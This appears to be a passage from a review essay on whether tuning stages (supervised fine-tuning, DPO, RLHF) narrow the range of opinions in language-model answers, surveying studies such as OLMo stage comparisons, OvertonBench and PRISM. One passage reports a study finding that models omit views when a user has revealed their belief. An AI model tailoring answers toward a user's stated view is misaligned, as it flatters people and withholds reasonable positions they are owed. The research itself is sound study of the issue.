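### Coverage and stance on two question sets

Lake and colleagues used two sets of questions. ConflictingQA has 434 short, controversial questions that a model can answer with yes, no or "it depends", such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. LIMA-OE has 50 open-ended questions, many from internet forums, such as who the greatest woman in history is. The researchers mainly compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had tuned with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. They also gave the base model a prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions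 and three sample questions with good answers, so that it would write like an assistant without retraining.

On ConflictingQA, the tuned model's answers were about 11 times as long as the base model's. Helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4, rose from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5. Repeated answers to the same question also grew more alike. The proportion of word stems that two answers shared rose from 0.17 to 0.36. So far, this similarity agrees with earlier reports of lost diversity.

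To find out what tuning had removed, the researchers compared one tuned answer with five base answers to each question. GPT-4 rated each base answer for helpfulness and for overlap with the tuned answer, from 1 (completely new information) to 5 (redundant). If tuning had suppressed useful material, some base answers would be both helpful and poorly covered by the tuned answer. On LIMA-OE, the poorly covered answers were mostly unhelpful, and the helpful ones tended to repeat what the tuned model had written. A simpler count of shared words showed the same pattern.

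For ConflictingQA, GPT-4 sorted five answers per question into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. The tuned model answered "both" far more often, and its five answers took the same stance much more often. Stances therefore varied less between answers, while individual answers covered more views, as in the invented example.

However, the stance test cannot distinguish a model that combines views in one answer from one that drops some views. Suppose A means yes, B means no, and C means closing the center only at weekends. An answer that explains A and B counts as "both", and so does one that explains all three. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider yes-or-no questions too unrealistic for measuring pluralism.

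The coverage test could detect the loss of C only if GPT-4 rated the base answer that argued for it as helpful. Base models write badly, so a two-sentence defense of an unusual position may score low because it is thin, even if the position is reasonable. The URIAL prompt partly addresses this problem, since it raised the base model's helpfulness on ConflictingQA to 4.00, and the tuned answers covered these better-written answers well. But the prompt also allows the model to decline some controversial topics, and it made the base model's answers more alike (0.23, up from 0.17), so it may already have removed some of the views the researchers were looking for.

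A language model's count of the views in a text may also be unreliable. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) built paragraphs from known opinions on 100 controversial topics and found that current models overestimate how many distinct opinions a paragraph contains. The models also misclassify concessions. "Cars are convenient, but the center should close" takes one side, so a judge that labels it "both" is wrong. Since tuned models often concede a point before answering, some of the rise in "both" may come from the judge's errors. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's judgments are imperfect and warn against concluding that tuned models will handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings.

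### Prompting the base model to write the tuned answer

If tuning only selects from what the base model could already write, a good enough prompt should produce the same answers without retraining. Lake and colleagues tested this on the base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, using increasingly informative prompts. They began with URIAL's human-written sample answers, then replaced these with answers from the tuned model. Next they chose sample questions similar to the one being asked. The most informative prompt also included a short GPT-4 summary of the tuned model's answer to that question.

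They drew five answers from the prompted base model and measured how many word stems the closest one shared with the tuned answer. With the summary, similarity for Llama 2 reached 0.33 on LIMA-OE and 0.31 on ConflictingQA. Two Llama 2 Chat answers to the same question have a similarity of 0.34 and 0.36 on these sets, so the closest base model answer was about as similar to the tuned answer as a second tuned answer would be, though less so on the controversial questions in ConflictingQA. GPT-4 also rated the match in content and format from 0 to 2 on 30 questions from each set, with averages of 1.73 on LIMA-OE and 1.40 on ConflictingQA.

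This is good evidence that tuning taught the model little new. It is weaker evidence about viewpoints, because the summary supplied the points to cover, so the result doesn't show that the base model would have chosen those views itself. Sample answers from the tuned model brought the base model's answers closer to the tuned model's even without a summary. The form of an assistant's answer therefore seems easy to elicit, but the base model needed help selecting which views to include.

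### Short answers to factual questions

Liu (2026) reports a much larger loss in *The Alignment Tax*. The base and tuned versions of Qwen3 14B each answered 200 questions ten times. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of mostly factual questions that people often get wrong. Liu grouped the answers by spelling, putting two in the same cluster if they shared at least 40% of their pairs of adjacent letters. The base model's ten answers formed 9.26 clusters on average, and the tuned model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into a single cluster on 28.5% of the questions for the tuned model, compared with 1% for the base model.

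Liu cut off every answer at 40 tokens, or about 27 words. That is too short to set out several positions, so the test excluded the answers combining several views that Lake and colleagues describe. When Liu raised the limit to 200 tokens on 50 of the questions, the tuned model's average rose from 3.02 clusters to 8.30. Its share of questions with only one cluster fell from 32% to 8%, while the base model's stayed near zero. But Liu also reports single-cluster shares of 33.5% for the tuned model and 0% for the base model on 200 questions with the longer limit, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

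The base model's 9.26 clusters largely reflect differences in wording rather than separate views, because few factual questions have nine plausible answers. The tuned model's answers formed a single cluster on 40% of the full set of 790 questions when Liu grouped the answers by spelling, and on 79% when a second model grouped them by meaning. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, for instance, the tuned model replied ten times in different words that they pass harmlessly through the body, which is the sort of agreement a developer would want.

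The loss also varies widely between developers. On the same 200 questions, the tuned Llama 3.2 3B averaged 7.27 clusters and the tuned Mistral 7B averaged 7.87. Liu's figures for Qwen show that tuning can make answers far more uniform, but they don't refute Lake and colleagues or establish that opinions were lost.

### Sameness across models

A reader who suspects that one assistant leaves something out can ask another, but this helps only if different assistants leave out different things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with a chatbot, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content lie close together. A similarity of 1 means that the embeddings of two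 texts point in the same direction.

In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had used pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible replies to the same request will be closer than that, since they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river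 and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among Jiang and colleagues' pairs, 61.2% exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but their answers exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as this stricter baseline, a much smaller difference than the original comparison suggests.

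Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the river is the dominant metaphor for time, appearing in 80.5% of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models. They point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing human habits. Nobody knows how often people would choose the river if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by asking paid participants online, but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most submissions.

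Neither group of researchers measured what tuning contributed. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, tuning, memorization and contamination with machine-written text as possible causes, and leave it to later work to determine which are responsible. Metaphors and mottos are also not opinions, but the findings still make it less safe to assume that a view missing from one assistant will appear in another.

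### How many people find their view in the answer

In OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted the views in models' answers directly, by asking people who hold those views. The study had 1,208 participants, chosen to resemble the US population, and 60 questions on politics, religion, family and other matters of value. Each participant took three questions, wrote their own view on each, and then rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight tuned models represented it. Participants also voted on each other's statements, and the researchers used these votes to group people with similar opinions.

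A view counts as covered if the people in its group give the answer an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". The votes on whether the government should tighten gun control yielded six views. An answer that satisfied only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position would cover two of the six, for a score of 0.33. If each view counts in proportion to its number of supporters, the same answer scores about 0.66.

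The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Covering exactly one view per question would give an average score of 0.169, which corresponds to about six views per question, so a typical answer satisfied the holders of a little over two. That supports Lake and colleagues in one respect, because tuned models do put more than one view into an answer, but on most questions they leave out more views than they include. When the researchers weighted views by their number of supporters, seven of the eight models scored below 0.524, the score for satisfying only the largest group on each question, so many answers failed to satisfy even that group.

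Poole-Dayan and colleagues also counted a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it, and the score rose to 0.687. Different models evidently satisfy different groups, contrary to the impression that assistants are nearly identical. But part of the increase must be due to chance, because each group has eight chances to pass the threshold. The groups are also small. About 60 people rated each question, so the result for a view held by 5% of them depends on about three people's ratings.

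An answer can include a person's view and still get a low rating from them, because participants judged the response as a whole. Someone who opposes all gun control may feel only partly represented by an answer that describes that position fairly among five others. Mentioning the right considerations may also not be enough. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares model-written reviews with human ones and reports that models covered individual aspects well, up to 98% of them for Gemini 2.5 when it wrote as different personas. The models were considerably worse at covering whole perspectives, meaning the combinations of judgments that real reviewers held.

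OvertonBench shows that tuned models fall well short of covering the views Americans hold, but it includes no base models, so it can't show whether tuning widened or narrowed the gap. A single answer from a base model would probably score even lower, because such an answer usually argues for one position. It would be more informative to compare several base answers taken together with several tuned answers taken together, as in the last column of the invented example.

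### Assistants compared with web search

The same difficulty affects *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported study from Copenhagen that compared 27 tuned systems, released between late 2022 and 2025, with ordinary Google results. The researchers gave each system 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. A model then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and the researchers grouped claims with the same meaning. They measured diversity as the number of equally common claims that would have the same entropy as the claims they found.

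Every system was less diverse than the search results. The pages that Google ranked highest, up to 40 per topic, averaged 3,110, while the most diverse system, GPT-5, averaged 2,621. Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) calls GPT-5's information at least 18.7% less varied, but GPT-5's average was 15.7% lower than the search average.

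GPT-5 scored 489 lower than search, but Wright and colleagues did not measure GPT-5's base model, so their results don't show how much of that difference is due to tuning. The results are compatible with a base model score of 2,900, in which case tuning removed 279 and other causes account for the remaining 210. They are also compatible with a base model score of 2,400, in which case tuning added 221.

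Many other causes are possible. Web pages have many authors, whereas all of a system's responses come from one model. Smaller models produced more diverse claims than larger ones, perhaps because large models memorize more. When the researchers supplied passages from web pages with the request, average diversity rose from about 940 to nearly 1,600. Diversity also increased with newer releases in every family except Qwen. All of these systems had been tuned, so tuning alone cannot explain why some were much more diverse than others. Most of the claims were also statements of fact, and a narrower selection of facts does not necessarily mean fewer opinions.

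### When one answer is enough

Whether a single confident answer is good quality control depends on what happened to the alternatives. In the watermelon seed example, the alternatives are mistakes or rewordings, and a model that kept giving them would be worse. The same is true of the base model's off-topic text. Lake and colleagues argue convincingly that much of what tuning removes is of this kind, so any measure that counts it as diversity will exaggerate the loss.

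However, a model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. On the full TruthfulQA set, a judge model marked only 54.6% of the tuned Qwen's answers as correct. Quality control requires the remaining answer to be the right one, and repeated sampling cannot establish that, even when all ten samples agree.

Questions of value need a different test because they have no single right answer. A model that drops a reasonable position has lost something, however well it writes about the others. But Sorensen and colleagues count a position as reasonable if it has either suggestive evidence or wide support, and the two can conflict. Under their definition, the view that there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark is reasonable if enough people believe it, even without evidence. One judge might then count an answer of "both" as pluralism, and another might count it as an error. Wu and Bodhwani suggest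 letting the set of acceptable views differ between groups. They also want developers to check automated judges against human judgments, particularly on views that may be unfamiliar to the automated judges.

Some omissions are hard to explain as quality control, however quality is defined. *POW* (2025) describes an audit that gave models writing tasks designed to draw out political positions indirectly. Most of the models seemed unable or unwilling to express the views of the authoritarian left or the liberal right. Large parties and a long literature support free-market liberalism, so a lack of supporters or arguments can't explain its absence.

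*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' written answers with the claims people made in real discussions, and found that the models covered fewer of those claims when the user had revealed their own belief. If a model explains a view to a neutral user but omits it for a committed one, it can evidently write about that view. The omission brings the answer closer to the user's belief without making it more accurate, because a view is no less reasonable when a different person asks. Lake and colleagues asked their questions neutrally, so the balanced answers they found may be less common when users state their opinions.

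## Which training stage narrows the range

The comparisons so far set a base model beside a finished assistant, with one to three stages of training in between. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before preference fine-tuning and may already remove much of the range, although the narrowing is usually attributed to preference fine-tuning. Separating the stages requires the intermediate versions of a model, which few developers publish. Much of the evidence therefore comes from OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases a copy of the model after every stage. SFT alone narrows the range in these models. Preference fine-tuning usually narrows it further, by an amount that varies widely between models and tasks.

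### An early dispute over two OpenAI models

The belief that RLHF causes mode collapse comes in large part from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by janus on the forum LessWrong. The post described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave some answers with far more confidence than an untuned GPT-3 model did. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, for example, it favored 97. Janus speculated about a link to RLHF, but OpenAI later revealed that it had fine-tuned this model on highly rated sample answers, without using RLHF.

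*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared. Across four prompts that called for a random number, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the tuned models. The researchers also retried a story that text-davinci-002 tended to end with a character leaving, and davinci, an older untuned model, produced that ending in six of ten attempts. They concluded that some other part of text-davinci-002's training probably caused its collapse.

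In the replies, one commenter had found text-davinci-003's poems far more uniform than text-davinci-002's, and argued that next-token entropy can miss this kind of sameness. A model may have many wordings available at each step and still end every story with a wedding. Conjecture later added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report did show lower entropy and worse calibration after RLHF. A handful of random-number prompts could not settle what RLHF does, but the episode did show that a model can collapse without it, and that outsiders who don't know how a vendor trained its model can easily blame the wrong stage.

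### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had the intermediate versions that the earlier dispute lacked. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model along three training lines:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then reinforcement learning followed.
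- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- **RL-Zero** models skipped SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six variants.

Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included news summaries, programming, stories and contested questions. The researchers removed any written-out reasoning, turned the answers into embeddings, and averaged the distance between answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance.

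| Task | Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| | Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| | RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| PRISM | Think | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| | Instruct | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| | RL-Zero | none | none | −5 | 95% |
| TruthfulQA | Think | −66 | −13 | 0 | 21% |
| | Instruct | −8 | −48 | −12 | 33% |
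| | RL-Zero | none | none | −1 | 99% |

The averages suggest that SFT causes the narrowing in the Think line and that SFT and DPO both contribute in the Instruct line. On PRISM, the task closest to questions of opinion, SFT narrows the range most in both lines. PRISM collects prompts on values and controversial subjects from people in 75 countries. Both lines end with 22% of the base model's variety on this task. By a related measure, 16 answers from the base model amounted to 4.6 distinct ones, and 16 from either finished assistant amounted to 1.6. Even within one model, the stage that narrows the range most depends on the subject. On TruthfulQA, which has mostly factual questions, Instruct lost 8% of its variety at SFT and 48% at DPO.

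Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Its average loss of 38% is therefore a net loss: the model had lost 62% of its variety, then regained some from a broader set of examples. On PRISM, the average distance between answers was 0.408 for the base model, 0.100 after Think's SFT and 0.141 after Instruct's. We don't know how the Instruct examples would have affected the base model directly.

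A late stage has less variety left to remove, so its effect looks smaller when measured as a percentage of the base model's variety. On PRISM, DPO removed 11% of the variety remaining after SFT in the Think line and 32% in the Instruct line. The 32% reduction is substantial, though it appears in the table as only 11 points.

The Think models remained narrow when Karouzos and colleagues forced them to answer without written-out reasoning. The distance on PRISM barely rose, from 0.091 to 0.102. The narrowness therefore comes from what the models learned, not from the reasoning they write out.

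#### Less variety, but still contradictory

Two answers about immigration can have similar embeddings because they share a layout and weigh the same considerations, yet reach opposite verdicts. A 78% fall in the distance between embeddings therefore doesn't mean that 78% of the opinions have gone. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. On their scale, 1 is neutral and a higher score means that the answers contradict one another on balance. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, the finished Think model 1.04 and the finished Instruct model 0.95.

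The Think model's answers thus still contradicted one another nearly as much as the base model's did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was taking different positions or was simply incoherent. The classifier is also poorly suited to long answers. It was trained on single sentences, so the researchers had to split each answer and compare sentences in the same position. In the Instruct line, the score dropped to 0.93 after SFT, and DPO raised it slightly to 0.97. If the score reflects stance at all, it also suggests that SFT is the stage that narrows the range.

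Some of the lost variety was poor writing. A language model acting as judge rated the finished assistants' PRISM answers above the base model's more than 90% of the time, which fits Lake and colleagues' argument that tuning removes a good deal of bad text. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among the correct answers alone. By this measure, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. PRISM has no correct answers to filter by, so the share of its 78% that was merely poor writing is unknown.

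#### What reinforcement learning left alone

According to the researchers, RL-Zero's reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. Its 95% on PRISM therefore doesn't clear RLHF, which uses human preferences, of narrowing the range of opinions. Verifiable rewards have little bearing on questions such as whether a country should admit more immigrants, and they hardly changed the models' answers to them. The models kept the base model's variety and most of its faults. The judge preferred RL-Zero's PRISM answers to the base model's between 52% and 63% of the time, depending on the variant, where 50% would mean no difference.

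Reinforcement learning could sharply reduce variety on tasks where the reward did apply. In the Instruct line, it removed 37 points of variety on grade-school mathematics. The RL-Zero results show that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model's opinions when the reward does not depend on them, but they do not show what happens when a reward model scores the opinions themselves.

### Narrowing at every stage in OLMo-2

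In an older model from the same family, preference training accounts for a larger share of the narrowing. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told models to answer at stated rates, for instance A 70% of the time and B 30%, and then asked for a single answer 200 times. They measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target for five targets, including a fair coin and an even spread over five numbers. The test doesn't involve opinions, but it avoids the question of whose proportions a model should match.

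For OLMo-2 7B, the average error was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO added 0.090, slightly more than the 0.085 that SFT added. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compared the same four versions on two sets of prompts and found that written answers also became less diverse at each stage.

Jang and colleagues also compared three pairs of base and tuned models from other developers. Public descriptions of Mistral 7B's tuning mention SFT but not RLHF, and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B, whose tuning included RLHF, went from 0.19 to 0.34, and Qwen2.5 7B, whose tuning included DPO, went from 0.20 to 0.54. Error rose more for Mistral than for Llama, but the developers also used different data, so this doesn't show that tuning with RLHF raises error less than tuning without it. Llama improved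 on the 70/30 target, where the tuned version came within 0.02 and the base version missed by 0.15.

Jang and colleagues tested whether any long period of further training would have the same effect. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the same base model and then trained to predict trillions more tokens that were not instructions and answers. This training left the ability intact. Qwen2.5-Coder's error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version's was 0.540.

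Their most direct experiment treats tuning as a quantity that can be turned up or down. If θ_base stands for the base model's weights and θ_tuned for the tuned model's, they built models with the weights

θ(α) = θ_base + α · (θ_tuned − θ_base)

Setting α to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 goes a quarter further in the same direction. The prompt stayed the same throughout. This avoids a confound in the stage comparison, where the base model's prompt included three sample answers and the tuned models' prompts gave the question in chat format.

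| Model and measure | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, SFT only: error | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| OLMo-2, SFT only: probability of top answer | 0.395 | 0.431 | 0.477 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5, all tuning: error | 0.198 | 0.291 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5, all tuning: probability of top answer | 0.588 | 0.635 | 0.849 | 0.947 |

A larger error alone could mean a shift in the answers, but the probability of the top answer rises too, so the models are also narrowing. The OLMo-2 update used only SFT, so this is good evidence that SFT can narrow a model without preference data. The chat format may add to the effect, since the tuned Qwen's error was 0.459 with the base model's prompt and 0.540 in chat format.

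These tests measure how a model samples, though the tuned models could still state the target percentages accurately when asked. Jang and colleagues also caution that each OLMo-2 stage builds on the one before it, so the figures show where error accumulates but not what each method would do alone.

Other stage-by-stage measurements differ on how much preference training adds to the narrowing. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers and measured, in bits, how far each model's choices were from those of the others. For OLMo 3.1 32B, this distance fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after SFT, then only to 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning. The model's own entropy fell along with it. Part of the drop at SFT came from the model learning to answer at all. Preference training could even weaken a habit that SFT had created. When told to pick a word, the base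 model never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After SFT it was the top answer at 14%, but DPO cut that to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%.

In story writing, preference training had a modest further effect. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It was 2.35 after SFT and fell to 2.17 with DPO and 2.19 with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. These similar results suggest that the choice between DPO and RLHF makes little difference, at least for stories. The branching factor fell less with an iterative form of DPO.

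### What the example answers contribute

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), like pretraining, trains a model to reproduce the proportions of opinions in its data, so its effect on the range depends on the example answers. If nearly every example on a contested subject takes the same position, the model learns to take that position nearly every time.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested this by training the same Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on each of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks and answers. They then asked the models 550 questions from PRISM, on subjects such as abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

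Training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and the change was complete within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, and the models learned the stances as a side effect.

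This is stronger evidence that the model's opinions shifted than that their range narrowed. More neutral answers may mean that the model now declines to take a position or that it explains several positions fairly, and the three labels do not distinguish between these. Still, the experiment shows how strongly the choice of examples can affect what a model says about a contested subject. It also helps explain why Alpaca and Tulu, both made from LLaMA by SFT alone, differed so much in how far their opinions were from the public's.

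Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with two widely used datasets. They report that it changed the stances very little, but their figures vary by method. DPO moved no stance by more than 0.13 on the three subjects they tabulate, while PPO raised supportive answers on climate change by 0.20, and SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised them by 0.27. Both increases exceed the 0.15 change that Alpaca produced on immigration.

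The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in style, so training on them does little to change a model's stance. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose two answers took opposite sides, DPO changed the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.53, while PPO, under its KL penalty, barely changed it. How much preference training alters a model's stances therefore depends on how the paired answers differ as well as on the training method.

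Karouzos and colleagues similarly attribute Think's steep loss of variety at SFT to the fact that its examples came from only two models, and they advise developers to draw on more. The advice is sensible, but their comparison does not test it cleanly, because the Instruct line had both more sources and a different starting point. Instruct also finished with no more variety than Think.

### Preference-tuned models beside instruction-tuned ones

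The best test of preference fine-tuning would take an SFT model, add only preference training, and measure what changes. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, come closer to this than most, because they mainly compare preference-tuned models with instruction-tuned ones. Their results don't cover base models, because the only one they included, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that they dropped it from both experiments.

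In one experiment, each model simulated 150 people and named the color each person associated with each of 199 words, twice per person. The score is higher when answers differ more between simulated people than between the same person's two attempts. Real participants scored 15.82, and no model came near that. Preference tuning lowered the models' scores by 0.495 on average, which is statistically significant but only about 3% of the human score.

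The other experiment used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of a thing. Preference tuning lowered this probability by 0.079. Among people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, but the models generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers aim their tuning at political subjects in particular.

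The model pairs don't fully isolate the effect of preference tuning. Zephyr, a preference-tuned Mistral, is paired with Mistral-Instruct, but the two share only a base model and also differ in their SFT data. OpenChat, the supposedly unaligned partner of Starling, had already been through reinforcement learning. A Gemma pair departed from the general pattern in some conditions. Without the Llama base model, every remaining pair used preferences from AI systems rather than people. The study supports a modest extra loss from preference tuning, but it doesn't show what human feedback contributes.

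### What "caused by RLHF" can mean

People often use "RLHF" to mean all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and that training does narrow the range of opinions. But RLHF in the strict sense, which is optimization against a reward model fitted to human judgments, is not necessary for the narrowing. The range narrowed without it in text-davinci-002 and the tuned Mistral, and in OLMo-2 it had begun to narrow before the developers used any preference data.

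None of these experiments applied strict RLHF directly to a base model, so it is still unclear whether strict RLHF alone would narrow one. RL-Zero started from a base model but used other rewards. Bhatia and colleagues used PPO with preference data but started from models that had been through SFT. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training sequences, including DPO before reinforcement learning and DPO after it, because a single sequence cannot separate a stage's effect from the effects of earlier stages. But all five also begin with SFT, since a model must first learn to reply with an option number.

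Human preferences may also be responsible for a large loss of range at SFT. The samples used to train text-davinci-002 were chosen for their high ratings, so judgments of quality shaped that model through SFT. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already tuned with human feedback. If preference training narrowed GPT-3.5, a model trained to imitate its answers can acquire the same narrowness without any preference stage of its own. That narrowing would appear in the stage-by-stage figures as an effect of SFT.

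## Raters and preference data: whose judgments, and of which answers

Preference data consist of raters' judgments and the answers they chose from, and either could narrow a model's range of opinions. The raters may hold similar views, or follow instructions that lead them to the same judgments. Even raters who disagree about nearly everything may all prefer familiar wording. If all the answers on offer take one position, no rater can choose another. There is fairly good evidence that changing the raters shifts a model's behavior, but much less that the raters' own views account for the narrowing.

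### What developers disclose about their raters

Developers have published little about the people who rate their models' answers. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, is one of the better documented cases. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values in their models, OpenAI used 40 contractors found through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of these, 53% were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI gave no such information for GPT-4.

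The number of raters can also overstate how many people shaped a model. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a system that answered questions by searching the web, reports that five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data.

Santurkar and colleagues found signs that raters' views carry over into models. The opinions of OpenAI's base model davinci matched those of Americans earning less than $30,000 best, with a score of 0.801, and those of Americans earning $100,000 or more worst, with 0.777. For the tuned text-davinci-003 the order reversed, with 0.692 for the poorest group and 0.708 for the richest. OpenAI's tuned models were also closer to the views of liberal, well-educated and non-religious people than to those of other groups. Santurkar and colleagues point out that these groups resemble InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young and had been to college.

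The resemblance is loose. Most of the raters lived outside the United States, whereas OpinionQA compares models with Americans, and the figures in *Decoding Alignment* don't cover the raters' income or politics. Santurkar and colleagues warn against inferring from a model's opinions who its raters were, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models. The tuned model from AI21 Labs resembled the same groups as the base models, so human feedback doesn't always move a model toward wealthy liberals. The poor match with people over 65 is not good evidence either, because although InstructGPT had almost no raters of that age, the base models, which had no raters, also matched older people badly.

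Even if the raters did cause the shift, their views would not explain how narrow text-davinci-003 became. A pool of liberal raters could explain why a liberal answer ranked first, but the model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and no demographic group is that united on contested questions. When Santurkar and colleagues artificially concentrated each political group's answers on its most popular option, the model's answers came close to the concentrated answers of liberals and moderates.

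### How much raters differ

Most preference datasets record too little about their raters to show how far people's judgments diverge. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and linked every rating to the rater's profile. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated each reply, from up to four of 21 models, on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The sample was broader than InstructGPT's, but it still leaned toward white, Western and educated people, and all participants spoke English.

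The participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 on average, with a standard deviation of about 15. Their ratings of how important it was for a model to reflect their own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so they were divided on this.

Participants chose their own subjects, so differences in their ratings could simply reflect differences in subject. But some happened to ask nearly the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed between people when the prompt was effectively the same.

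These differences affect how models rank. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. The chance selection of participants also matters. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the groups' preferred models were spread fairly evenly over the ten leading ones.

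They then simulated groups of people choosing one model for everybody. Models chosen only by men tended to suit other people less well. Surprisingly, models chosen by groups of 100 white Americans suited the whole US sample slightly better than models chosen by representative groups of 100, but they suited non-white participants less well. No choice pleased most people, and even the most popular model among Americans had only a 45% chance of giving a participant's favorite reply of those on screen, compared with about 25% by chance.

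In this last result, even a perfectly representative panel that has to choose one model leaves more than half the public preferring another. Using a panel of men mainly changes which people those are. Varied raters can therefore put disagreement into the data, but whether any of it remains after training depends on how developers combine the judgments into a score and train the model to maximize it.

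### Changing the raters and keeping the training method

Two experiments come close to testing the raters' contribution directly. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used DPO to train Llama base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on preferences from PRISM's raters. One version used the whole pool. Another used a panel of 145 people, drawn by the kind of lottery used for citizens' assemblies to match US adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. A third kept everyone but weighted each rater by their chance of selection in the lottery.

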